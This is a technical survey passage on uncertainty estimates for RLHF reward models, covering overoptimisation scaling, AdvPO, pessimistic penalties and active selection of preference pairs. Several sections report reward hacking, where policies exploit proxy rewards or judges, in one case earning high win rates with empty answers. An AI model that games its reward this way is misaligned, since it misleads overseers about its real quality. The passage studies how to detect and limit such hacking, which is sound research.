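*RewardUQ* compared Bayesian linear heads (its name for the Laplace method), small heads, adapters and dropout on the same data. It tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, then repeated the training on sets of 77,000 and 273,000. It ran the final test on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on 26 million comparisons. It tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

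A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them with the accuracy w in one score:

confident-true / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model with 80% accuracy, a confident-true rate of 40%, and a confident-false rate of 4% would score 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

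This definition of confidence can be too strict, because two rewards can be uncertain for the same reason. In the running example, B has features (0.5, 1.5), and another response has features (1.5, 1.5). The large-sample ellipse gives them rewards of 1.11 ± 2.39 and 2.10 ± 2.51, and these intervals mostly overlap. But the responses are equally brief, so the uncertainty about brevity's weight cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The gap is 0.99 ± 0.55, so the second response is clearly better.

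The results don't favour any one method:

- The starting model and its size mattered most. Methods that keep the embedding fixed did much better with the Skywork reward models than with general models.
- With general models, adapters and dropout did better than the fixed-embedding methods, probably because they can adjust the features.
- The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads on UltraFeedback.
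- Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

The average gap between predicted and observed win rates was usually at most 10 percentage points. *RewardUQ* also measures how far the observed win rate falls outside the predicted interval. This error was usually below 0.04 but rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

A low bound error is limited evidence of good uncertainty estimates, because a model that reports no uncertainty can also have one. Each pair counts in both orders, so a model with zero-width intervals has a bound error of exactly half its ordinary calibration error. *RewardUQ* required a bound error of at most 0.01 during tuning, which such a model would meet with a calibration error of 0.02. The study also didn't use the reward models to train policies, so its results don't show which method best prevents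 reward hacking.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration of overoptimisation in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

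Their study didn't find a clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had each proxy choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. A straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached with the smallest proxy. A line in log M explained almost as much, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. If the peak gain is proportional to √log M, then going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%.

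In their theory, the gain over the starting model can't exceed about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy close to the starting model can't concentrate on the best responses, which gives the limit in K. The limit in M arises because the learner can only recognise good responses among those that raters have compared. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

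The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. With a linear reward, comparing a few responses can determine the weights, and therefore the reward of every other response. Real reward models are presumably somewhere between these extremes.

Updating the reward model during training doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimisation. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), when the reward model was trained only on scores, the policy overoptimised each new version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more resistant. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in DPO too, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete.

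### AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, were early to use a last-layer ellipsoid to restrain training. Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable final-layer weights that the ellipsoid allows. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as the human-preferred answers in the dataset. The policy then maximises

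θ̂·g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

minus the usual KL penalty, where b is the radius. This is the lower bound from pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the average reference embedding as the reference vector. The team chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by trial, so the ellipsoid has no stated confidence level.

In a test with a gold reward model and no KL penalty, ordinary PPO overoptimised the proxy reward, and AdvPO largely avoided this. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew, and it tracked that gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models did. The team then trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarise. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided when its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie.

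| AdvPO against | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| Penalty from an ensemble of three 3B models | 43% / 26.5% / 30.5% | 77% / 3% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

Much of the improvement on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Both methods in the second row use the references, so that row isolates the effect of the uncertainty penalty. If the two methods were equally good, margins at least this large would occur about 7% of the time for dialogue and 12% for summaries. Both results favor the penalty, though each is modest evidence on its own.

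### Why the matrix should use differences

AdvPO's matrix M adds up φφᵀ for every individual response in the data, whereas the linear theory adds up x xᵀ for the difference within each pair. The two are related. If s is the sum of a pair's embeddings, then

φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ = ½ x xᵀ + ½ s sᵀ

The first term is genuine information, but it gets half the weight it should. The second term counts whatever the two responses have in common as if raters had tested it. AdvPO's width can therefore be at most √2 times too large, but it can be too small by any factor.

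Suppose raters make 100 comparisons between responses with features (1, 1) and (0, 1). The responses are always equally brief, so their choices provide no information about the brevity weight. With λ = 1, the matrix of differences gives that weight a width of 1, however many such comparisons there are. AdvPO's matrix is

M = [[101, 100], [100, 201]]

which gives a width of 0.10, and after 10,000 comparisons the width would be 0.01. The proof behind AdvPO's ellipsoid fails in this case. It adapts an argument for bandits in which each response gets its own yes or no, but here one can change the brevity weight by any amount without changing a single predicted choice.

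Adding the ten brevity comparisons from the running example, between (0, 1) and (0, 0), doesn't fix the problem. Without the ridge term, the correct widths are 0.10 for completeness and 0.32 for brevity, while AdvPO's are 0.14 and 0.10. AdvPO's matrix therefore makes brevity look like the better-known weight. Tuning b can't correct this, because b scales both widths equally, and neither can subtracting reference responses, because that changes g but not M.

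AdvPO can still work in practice because M measures how unusual a response is. A policy that exploits the reward model often drifts towards responses unlike any in the data, and M will flag those. M is more likely to miss a familiar feature that raters never had a reason to judge.

### Penalties on uncertain rewards

Most other methods lower each response's reward separately. Common rules for an ensemble use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An imaginary opponent may replace the distribution of plausible rewards with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting reward is

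−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E averages over the plausible rewards. This approaches the average when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). The paper sets β to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which leaves nothing extra to tune, though it allows for a different multiple.

That default can be extremely cautious. In the running example, the large-sample variances are 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. At β = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.97 for A and 0.63 for B, so A ranks first, as it did under pessimistic choice. But at β = 0.02, within the range cited for InstructGPT, they fall to −0.27 and −22.6, so response C, whose reward is always zero, ranks first despite strong evidence that A is better. The choice of baseline matters here too, because measuring all rewards relative to A would keep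 A first.

The normal approximation also risks giving a value far below every score in the ensemble. If five members score a response 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, then at β = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.84, while the approximation gives −3.4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because estimating the full distribution from a few scores is even harder than estimating its mean and variance. With five members, the variance estimate already has a typical error of 71%. The paper is theoretical and includes no training experiments.

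Banerjee and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and multiply the KL term for each response by its reward variance, so the policy moves less where the reward is uncertain. (Their published formula for the best policy, π_ref·exp(r/(βσ²)) up to scaling, omits a constant that has to be subtracted from r before dividing by σ². Without it, the policy would depend on the arbitrary zero point.)

They trained 80 policies with each method and counted how many ended up worse than the starting model. With GPT-2 and the ten-head ensemble, 29% of the ordinary PPO policies were worse, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. The average reward was about the same for both methods. The other six experiments showed a similar pattern, but their variances came from language models that estimated how much people would disagree about a text's style. This variance reflects differences in taste, so more data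 would not reduce it.

Even the GPT-2 result has another possible explanation. The ensemble's variances were mostly well above 1, while ordinary PPO used a KL weight of 1, so the variance-aware policies also had a stronger penalty overall. Comparing them with PPO at a constant KL weight equal to the average variance would show whether targeting the uncertain responses helps.

More caution can lead to worse results. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard worst-case method reached a lower peak gold reward than ordinary PPO. *Pessimism's Paradox* found that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on new responses.

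### Checking the intervals

A developer can test the interval calculation without new labels. The developer treats the fitted reward model as the truth, simulates raters' choices on the same pairs, refits the model and checks how often the new intervals contain the original reward gaps. If 95% intervals contain far fewer than 95% of those gaps, the method is wrong even under ideal conditions. This test would expose both the missing slopes and the use of individual embeddings, but it can't reveal missing features.

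The next test is to have about 100 people judge each of a few dozen new pairs and check whether the win rates fall inside the predicted ranges. That many raters can measure each win rate to within about 10 percentage points. The predicted ranges should come from the uncertainty in the reward gap, since combining two separate reward intervals can make the ranges too wide. The final step is to repeat the calculation with every interval shrunk to its midpoint. If the results barely change, the stated widths add little to the predictions.

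Those pairs should include responses unlike the training data, such as answers from a heavily optimised policy or on a subject left out of training. The intervals should be wider for such responses, and the largest errors should tend to occur where the intervals are widest. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving in which this relationship was weak for language reward models.

During training, the developer can keep checking the reward model on the policy's latest answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this every 50 steps, recording the KL divergence and how often the proxy and gold models agree on pairs of new answers. Without a gold model, the developer can use a small batch of new human comparisons instead. If agreement falls while the stated uncertainty stays low, the intervals don't account for the errors that the policy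 exploits.

Finding errors shared by a whole ensemble requires an outside measure of quality, but with only one such measure, its own errors cannot be distinguished from errors that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two. They calculate the members' errors against each measure and take the covariance between the two sets of results. The measures' own errors cancel if they are independent, which is more plausible for a program that checks answers and a separate judge than for two similar language models.

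## Spending a limited labelling budget

A team that pays raters for comparisons can ignore regret and choose pairs purely for what it will learn from them, since only the final model matters. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner selects the examples to be labelled. There are usually plenty of pairs to choose from, because generating answers is cheap compared with paying raters to judge them. A thousand prompts with ten answers each give 45,000 pairs.

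### D-optimal design

The classical approach is to label the comparisons that shrink the confidence set fastest. The volume of the large-sample ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det H), where det H is the determinant of the Hessian. A D-optimal design (D for determinant) is a choice of comparisons that maximizes det H.

One more comparison with feature difference x adds σ′·x xᵀ to the Hessian. By a standard identity,

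det(H + σ′·x xᵀ) = det H · (1 + σ′·xᵀH⁻¹x)

The best single pair to add is therefore the one with the largest σ′·xᵀH⁻¹x, the slope times the squared width. The width is large in directions that raters have rarely tested, and the slope is small for pairs with an obvious winner, where saturation makes the answer uninformative.

In the running example, H = diag(19.7, 2.4). One more brevity comparison adds 0.24 to the second entry and raises the determinant by 10%, while one more completeness comparison adds 0.197 to the first entry and raises the determinant by 1%. A team that always collected whichever comparison raised the determinant more would collect only brevity comparisons until it had 100 of each, and would then alternate. If the team had split its original 110 comparisons evenly, with the same win rates, the determinant would have been three times as large and the ellipse's area over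 40% smaller.

Pairs of whole responses can be more informative. Comparing A with B would raise the determinant by 24%, and comparing B with C would raise it by 18%. Both pairs have a squared width of 0.95, but the slope is higher for A and B because their estimated rewards are nearly equal.

Raters usually work through batches, and pairs in a batch can duplicate one another. If the team ranked pairs by their current value and took the top 200, every one could be a brevity comparison. The team can avoid this by updating H after each pick, which requires no new labels. Shen, Sun and Ton use a faster approximation. They calculate the determinant as if raters had labelled every candidate, use a derivative to estimate how much removing each pair would reduce it, and keep the pairs with the largest estimated reductions.

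### Choosing every pair before labelling starts

A team can also plan all its labelling in advance if it leaves out the slopes, which depend on the unknown weights. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, ODPO. It computes each candidate pair's share of the budget with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which starts from equal shares and repeatedly moves some of the budget to the pair whose reward gap would be most uncertain under the current shares. Raters then label all the pairs, and the team fits the weights once.

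The guarantee uses a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that the best design for d features and T comparisons gives every candidate pair a width of at most √(d/T). In the running example, splitting the 110 comparisons evenly would give both single-feature comparisons a width of √(2/110) = 0.13, compared with 0.32 for the brevity comparison under the actual split. For any prompt, the loss from choosing the response with the highest estimated reward is at most the radius times √(d/T). The radius is of order √d, so the loss is at most of order d/√T.

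Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can improve on ODPO's worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But that worst case is severe for a language model. The paper assumes that θ and the features have length at most 1, so the loss is at most 2. With an embedding of d = 4,096 entries, d/√T falls below 2 only after about four million comparisons, ignoring constants.

### Prompts that random sampling misses

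Most projects pick prompts at random. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can keep the loss from shrinking to zero. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference is (1, 0) on N − 1 prompts and (−½, √3/2) on the other. The true weights are α·(½, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

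If the team can afford far fewer than N labels, it will probably never sample the odd prompt. If α is also large, raters will almost certainly prefer the first response every time. The best-fitting weights of length at most α are then (α, 0), which rank the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order. With 100,000 prompts, 1,000 labels and α = 23, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the policy loses 11.5 in reward on that prompt.

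Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt, which makes the result look more alarming than it is. The average loss over all prompts is about 0.0001. Their example matters if the rare prompt is important, such as a question about a drug overdose, and much less if the team cares about average quality.

Their remedy, APO, searches all prompts and pairs for the greatest width, and would reach the odd prompt by its second label. They prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks like d√(κ/T). In their example, though, κ is about ten billion, so the bound is in the thousands even without its constants.

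*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) handles prompts that arrive in a fixed order. The learner asks for a label only if the pair's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With a width threshold of 0.3 in the running example, it would skip A against C, whose width is 0.23, and ask about A against B, whose width is 0.97. If the best response to each prompt has a reward at least Δ higher than any other, the learner needs on the order of d²/Δ² labels, however many prompts arrive. A version for DPO matched the performance of ordinary DPO with about half the labels.

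### Stopping once the winner is clear

A wide interval isn't always worth narrowing. If the reward gap between two responses is between 2 and 8, the team already knows which is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the gap's interval) − |estimated gap|

which is how far the interval extends past zero on its shorter side. With the large-sample ellipse, this is 2.28 for A against B and 1.28 for B against C. It is −0.44 for A against C, so the rule never asks about that pair.

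Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels. Suppose there are d features, each tested by its own pair. One has a small weight ε and the rest have weight 1. A rule based on width alone spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to determine every winner. Zhao and Jun's rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

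This comparison depends on the goal of getting the winner of every pair right. Most of the extra labels go to near-ties, where choosing the wrong response lowers the reward only slightly. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one. That is reasonable if training will use the whole ranking, but a team that wants only a good final policy could stop labelling sooner.

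They also give a more elaborate algorithm and prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a factor of κ/8 of the fewest any method could need. This factor is about 19 if gaps can reach 5, and the other terms can be much larger than the main one. In the running example, the formula for the warm-up phase requires about 90,000 labels before the algorithm starts choosing comparisons actively. At the end, raters repeat all the comparisons from the main phase, because the algorithm's confidence interval isn't valid for pairs chosen using earlier results. They used a practical version with a short warm-up in their simulations.

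### Tests on frozen embeddings

Selection rules are easiest to compare when only a small reward model is trained on top of a fixed language model. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight rules this way, using embeddings from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each and used each rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs. An existing reward model labelled the chosen pairs. They measured how well the learned reward model ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good the answer it scored highest was.

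D-optimal selection did better than the other rules, including the one that picks the pairs with the largest estimated gap, and its results varied least between runs. This held whether or not it took earlier batches into account. It improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. All the rules improved when raters could compare answers to different prompts, especially the rule that picks the pairs closest to a tie.

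Zhao and Jun used a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a linear reward and human choices from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They bought labels in batches of 50 and averaged over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than the five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the closest estimated ties started slowly and almost caught up. (They attribute the first result to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels, but the formula they give for it contains slopes, which depend on the labels through the estimated weights.)

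They then had each reward model choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave higher scores to the answers chosen with their rule, but the advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

Das and colleagues also report that APO needs far fewer labels than random sampling. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In a second test, with a 2-billion-parameter model and dialogue data, the policy trained with APO won about 60% of comparisons against one trained on random pairs. However, they had deliberately filled more than half of the second test's pool of pairs with near-ties, which they expected to hurt random sampling.

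These tests come close to the linear theory's assumptions, and they suggest that selection helps when the features are fixed. They don't show whether selection still reduces the number of labels needed when training changes the whole language model.

### Three larger tests

Three studies from 2026 trained language models on selected pairs, with very different results. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat its baselines with a sixth of the data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain over random pairs.

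| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Tulu 3, 8 billion | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Candidate answers | 16 from the current policy | One from each of 30 models | Several from the current policy |
| Best or only active rule | Most uncertain win probability | Largest plausible reward gap | Most varied prompts, then largest implied gap |
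| Training | Reward model and policy together | DPO on the finished dataset | DPO on fresh answers |
| Source of labels | Simulated Bradley–Terry rater | Language-model judge | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Main measure | Win rate against the starting model | Benchmarks | Win rate and benchmarks |

#### Online training and pair choice at DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

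- Offline training collects all comparisons on the starting model's answers, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic training collects new answers from the latest policy every 25,600 comparisons and retrains from the start.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the rater compares two of them, chosen at random.
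- Information-directed training does the same but chooses the two answers whose predicted win probability varies most across an ensemble of 100 small reward heads.

The tenfold saving comes from comparing information-directed training with offline training, so it combines two gains. Online training adds fresh answers and frequent updates to offline training, and information-directed training also chooses which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both gains are large, but they state a saving only for the two together, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be credited to pair selection alone.

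The online method also needed a change to the training rule, because earlier versions improved for a while and then got much worse. The policy update uses each pair in both orders, so the signals for the two answers are equal and opposite. Adding a small positive number to both signals (the paper's "affirmative nudge") prevented the decline.

The paper's larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

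win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. They then predicted that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. The offline experiment had 200,000 labels, so this extends its curve by a factor of 5,000. Together, the tenfold and 1,000-fold savings imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline training. If that ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

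The raters' choices also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is unusual. The raters were simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same simulator evaluated the final policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have looked better.

#### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs of answers to label for about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote answers, and an ensemble of small reward heads estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty. A selection rule picked two answers for a language-model judge to score, and the answer with the higher score counted as preferred. They then updated the ensemble with the new labels.

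Two new rules are designed to pick pairs with large gaps. DRTS draws two reward functions at random from the ensemble and picks the best answer under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible probability of beating the other. The table shows how many percentage points the starting model's scores rose after training on each rule's full dataset. The last column is for a separate reward model, tested on RewardBench 2.

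| Pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of four | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random answers, with another of the four | 3.7 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
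| Large and small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The benchmarks cover school mathematics, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods and general answer quality, in that order. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.8 points for the mean or 2 points for the reward model.

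Policies trained on pairs chosen by the three rules from the dueling-bandit literature did worse than policies trained on random pairs. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to keep regret low, so they often compared two strong answers. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a strong answer with a much weaker one. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the dueling-bandit rules. DRTS and DeltaUCB reduced the number of labels needed by much less for the reward model, which took about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

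More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. A language model also supplied the training labels, so some of this gain could reflect preferences shared by the labeller and the judge. But DRTS also did better than random pairs on each of the other three benchmarks, by 4.7 points on average.

The method saves labels, not computing. Generating thirty answers to each of 60,000 prompts produces 1.8 million answers, most of which are never used in a pair. This is worthwhile if each label requires a doctor's time, but not if a cheap model can label everything.

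#### Random pairs as a baseline

Oh and colleagues tested one active rule in online DPO, which trains on answers from the current policy. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most. It then picks the pairs of answers with the largest implied reward gap, a term in the DPO loss that is calculated from the policy itself.

Random pairs had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, and a lower one in the other 10. Each method was run three times per combination. A split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the methods were equally good and the combinations independent. Random pairs did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. In one of these, a 1.7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and in 66% after training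 on the active rule's pairs.

The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, 20.2 times as long as random pairs, which took 9 seconds. Three minutes of computing might cost little compared with human labels, but here the active rule did not reduce the number of labels needed.

Some models had high win rates even though training had ruined them. In one run with a 2-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained for safety, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. On the harmlessness data, the active rule seemed to prevent this. With the same model and reward model, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs but did not fall with the active rule. However, the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points over three runs, which is what one collapsed run would produce. On the UltraFeedback prompts,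 the active rule had similar average losses in three of the nine combinations.

### Why pairs with large gaps can train a policy

DRTS and DeltaUCB succeed with comparisons that have an obvious winner because improving a policy mainly requires knowing which answer to make more likely. Their success seems to contradict the theory because such comparisons give little information about the size of the reward gap, but a policy can improve without that information.

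For one comparison, a DPO step changes the policy in proportion to

β·(y − σ(m)) · ∇[log π(first) − log π(second)]

where y is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses, and m is the reward gap implied by the current policy. Training starts from the reference policy, so m is zero and σ(m) is ½ for every pair. If the true gap is g, the average of y is σ(g), and the average push is σ(g) − ½.

| True reward gap | Information about its size, σ′(g) | Average first push, σ(g) − ½ |
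|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.49 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Repeated labels on a near-tie are the most informative about the gap, but they push the policy one way about as often as the other, so their effects mostly cancel. Labels on a pair with a gap of 5 push the policy the right way 99% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues give a similar explanation, that larger gaps provide a less noisy training signal.

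The same argument applies to a reward model early in training, since its loss has the same logistic form. This may be why DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table, which we would not expect from the saturation argument alone. The language-model judge may also matter, because it picks whichever answer has the higher average score, so its labels on near-ties may not carry the graded information that Bradley–Terry raters would provide.

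Large gaps aren't enough to train a good reward model if all the pairs differ in the same way. DeltaQwen, which always treats the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, gave the best average policy in the table but by far the worst reward model. In the linear theory, a dataset whose feature differences all point in one direction gives a Hessian with a determinant of zero, however large the gaps are. A policy can still improve by moving in that direction, but a reward model also has to score answers that differ in other ways. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's poor reward model score to this lack of variety. Its policy advantage also disappeared when they replaced DPO with two related training methods.

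Like a reward model, a policy can't learn from pairs with large gaps how to trade off two good qualities, such as completeness and brevity.

Asghari and colleagues avoid the conflict by choosing different pairs for the two purposes. The rater compares the pair with the most uncertain outcome, and the reward model learns from that label. The policy also trains on other pairs, including the answers with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16, with the reward model supplying the preference. Apart from the nudge, the strength of the update is the predicted win probability minus ½, the same quantity as in the table. The policy thus benefits from large gaps without using labels on them. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same labelled pairs must serve both purposes.

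### What could explain the different results

The simplest difference between the two studies is the baseline. Asghari and colleagues measure their saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues draw their random pairs from the current policy, so their baseline already includes the gain from online training. Their result therefore conflicts only with the part of Asghari and colleagues' saving that comes from choosing which pairs to label.

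The rules also use different criteria, as the running example shows. The intervals in this table come from the large-sample ellipse. DeltaUCB combines the separate reward intervals of the two responses, so its value for the pair A and B is higher than 2.50, the largest reward gap between them that the ellipse allows.

| What the rule maximises | A with B | B with C | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the determinant (D-optimal) | 24% | 18% | 1% |
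| Width of the pair (Das and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Half-width minus estimated gap (Zhao and Jun) | 2.28 | 1.28 | −0.44 |
| Spread of the win probability (Asghari and colleagues) | 20 points | 17 points | 4 points |
| Highest plausible reward of one response minus lowest plausible reward of the other (DeltaUCB) | 3.05 | 3.49 | 1.55 |

Only DeltaUCB pairs B with C. C is clearly a poor answer, so the rules for live use drop it, but that also makes it a useful contrast in training.

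Oh and colleagues' rule also looks for large gaps, so gap size can't be the full explanation. But their rule measures gaps with the policy being trained. At the first step that policy equals the reference policy, so every implied gap is zero and the rule can't rank the pairs. Later, the largest implied gaps belong to the pairs on which the policy has already moved furthest from the reference. If the judge agrees with the policy on such a pair, the update is small, with a strength of 0.12 at an implied gap of 2, compared with 0.5 at a gap of zero. DeltaUCB instead measures gaps with a separate ensemble, and DPO starts only after the dataset is complete, so every pair starts with an update strength of 0.5.

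The pool of candidate answers probably matters as much as the rule for choosing among them. Thirty models of very different sizes write answers of very different quality, so a selection rule can pick pairs with large gaps in quality. Answers sampled from one policy tend to resemble each other, so even the best rule helps less. Relatedly, Oh and colleagues argue that answers from the current policy are already informative enough for random selection to work well. DeepMind drew 16 answers per prompt, which gives 120 pairs to choose from, but their quality still varies only as much as one model's answers do.

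The studies measure success differently. When the same judge provides both the labels and the win rates, a policy can score well by exploiting that judge, as the empty answers show. Benchmarks are harder to exploit in this way, but they may miss improvements in style that people would notice. None of the three studies used human raters for its main comparison.

A team can run a pilot to find out whether selecting pairs works better than random sampling on its own data. It spends the same small budget on random pairs and on selected pairs from the same candidate answers, trains on each set with the same method, and has people compare the resulting policies. It should test any reward model on a separate random sample, because accuracy on pairs chosen for being hard or easy is a poor measure of accuracy on typical pairs.

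## When human judgements do not fit the model

A confidence set shrinks as labels accumulate, even when no weights describe how the raters choose. A team can therefore end up with a very small set around the wrong answer.

### Circular preferences

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If each response has its own indicator feature, θ is a list of three rewards. Each response beats one rival 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, so the maximum likelihood fit gives all three the same reward. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the large-sample confidence ellipse puts every reward gap within 0.13 of zero, which implies win rates between 47% and 53%. With 100,000 per pair, the implied win rates narrow to between 49.7% and 50.3%, but the observed rate is still 70%.

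The misfit is obvious here, because 700 wins out of 1,000 is more than 12 standard deviations from 500. Misfit is much harder to detect when most pairs have only one label, as in typical preference datasets. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that the usual test, from 1940, has poor power and does not suit large, sparse sets of comparisons. The paper's framework also covers Bradley–Terry, but it needs extra information if no pair has more than one comparison. Collecting rankings also hides cycles, because a single ranking cannot contain one.

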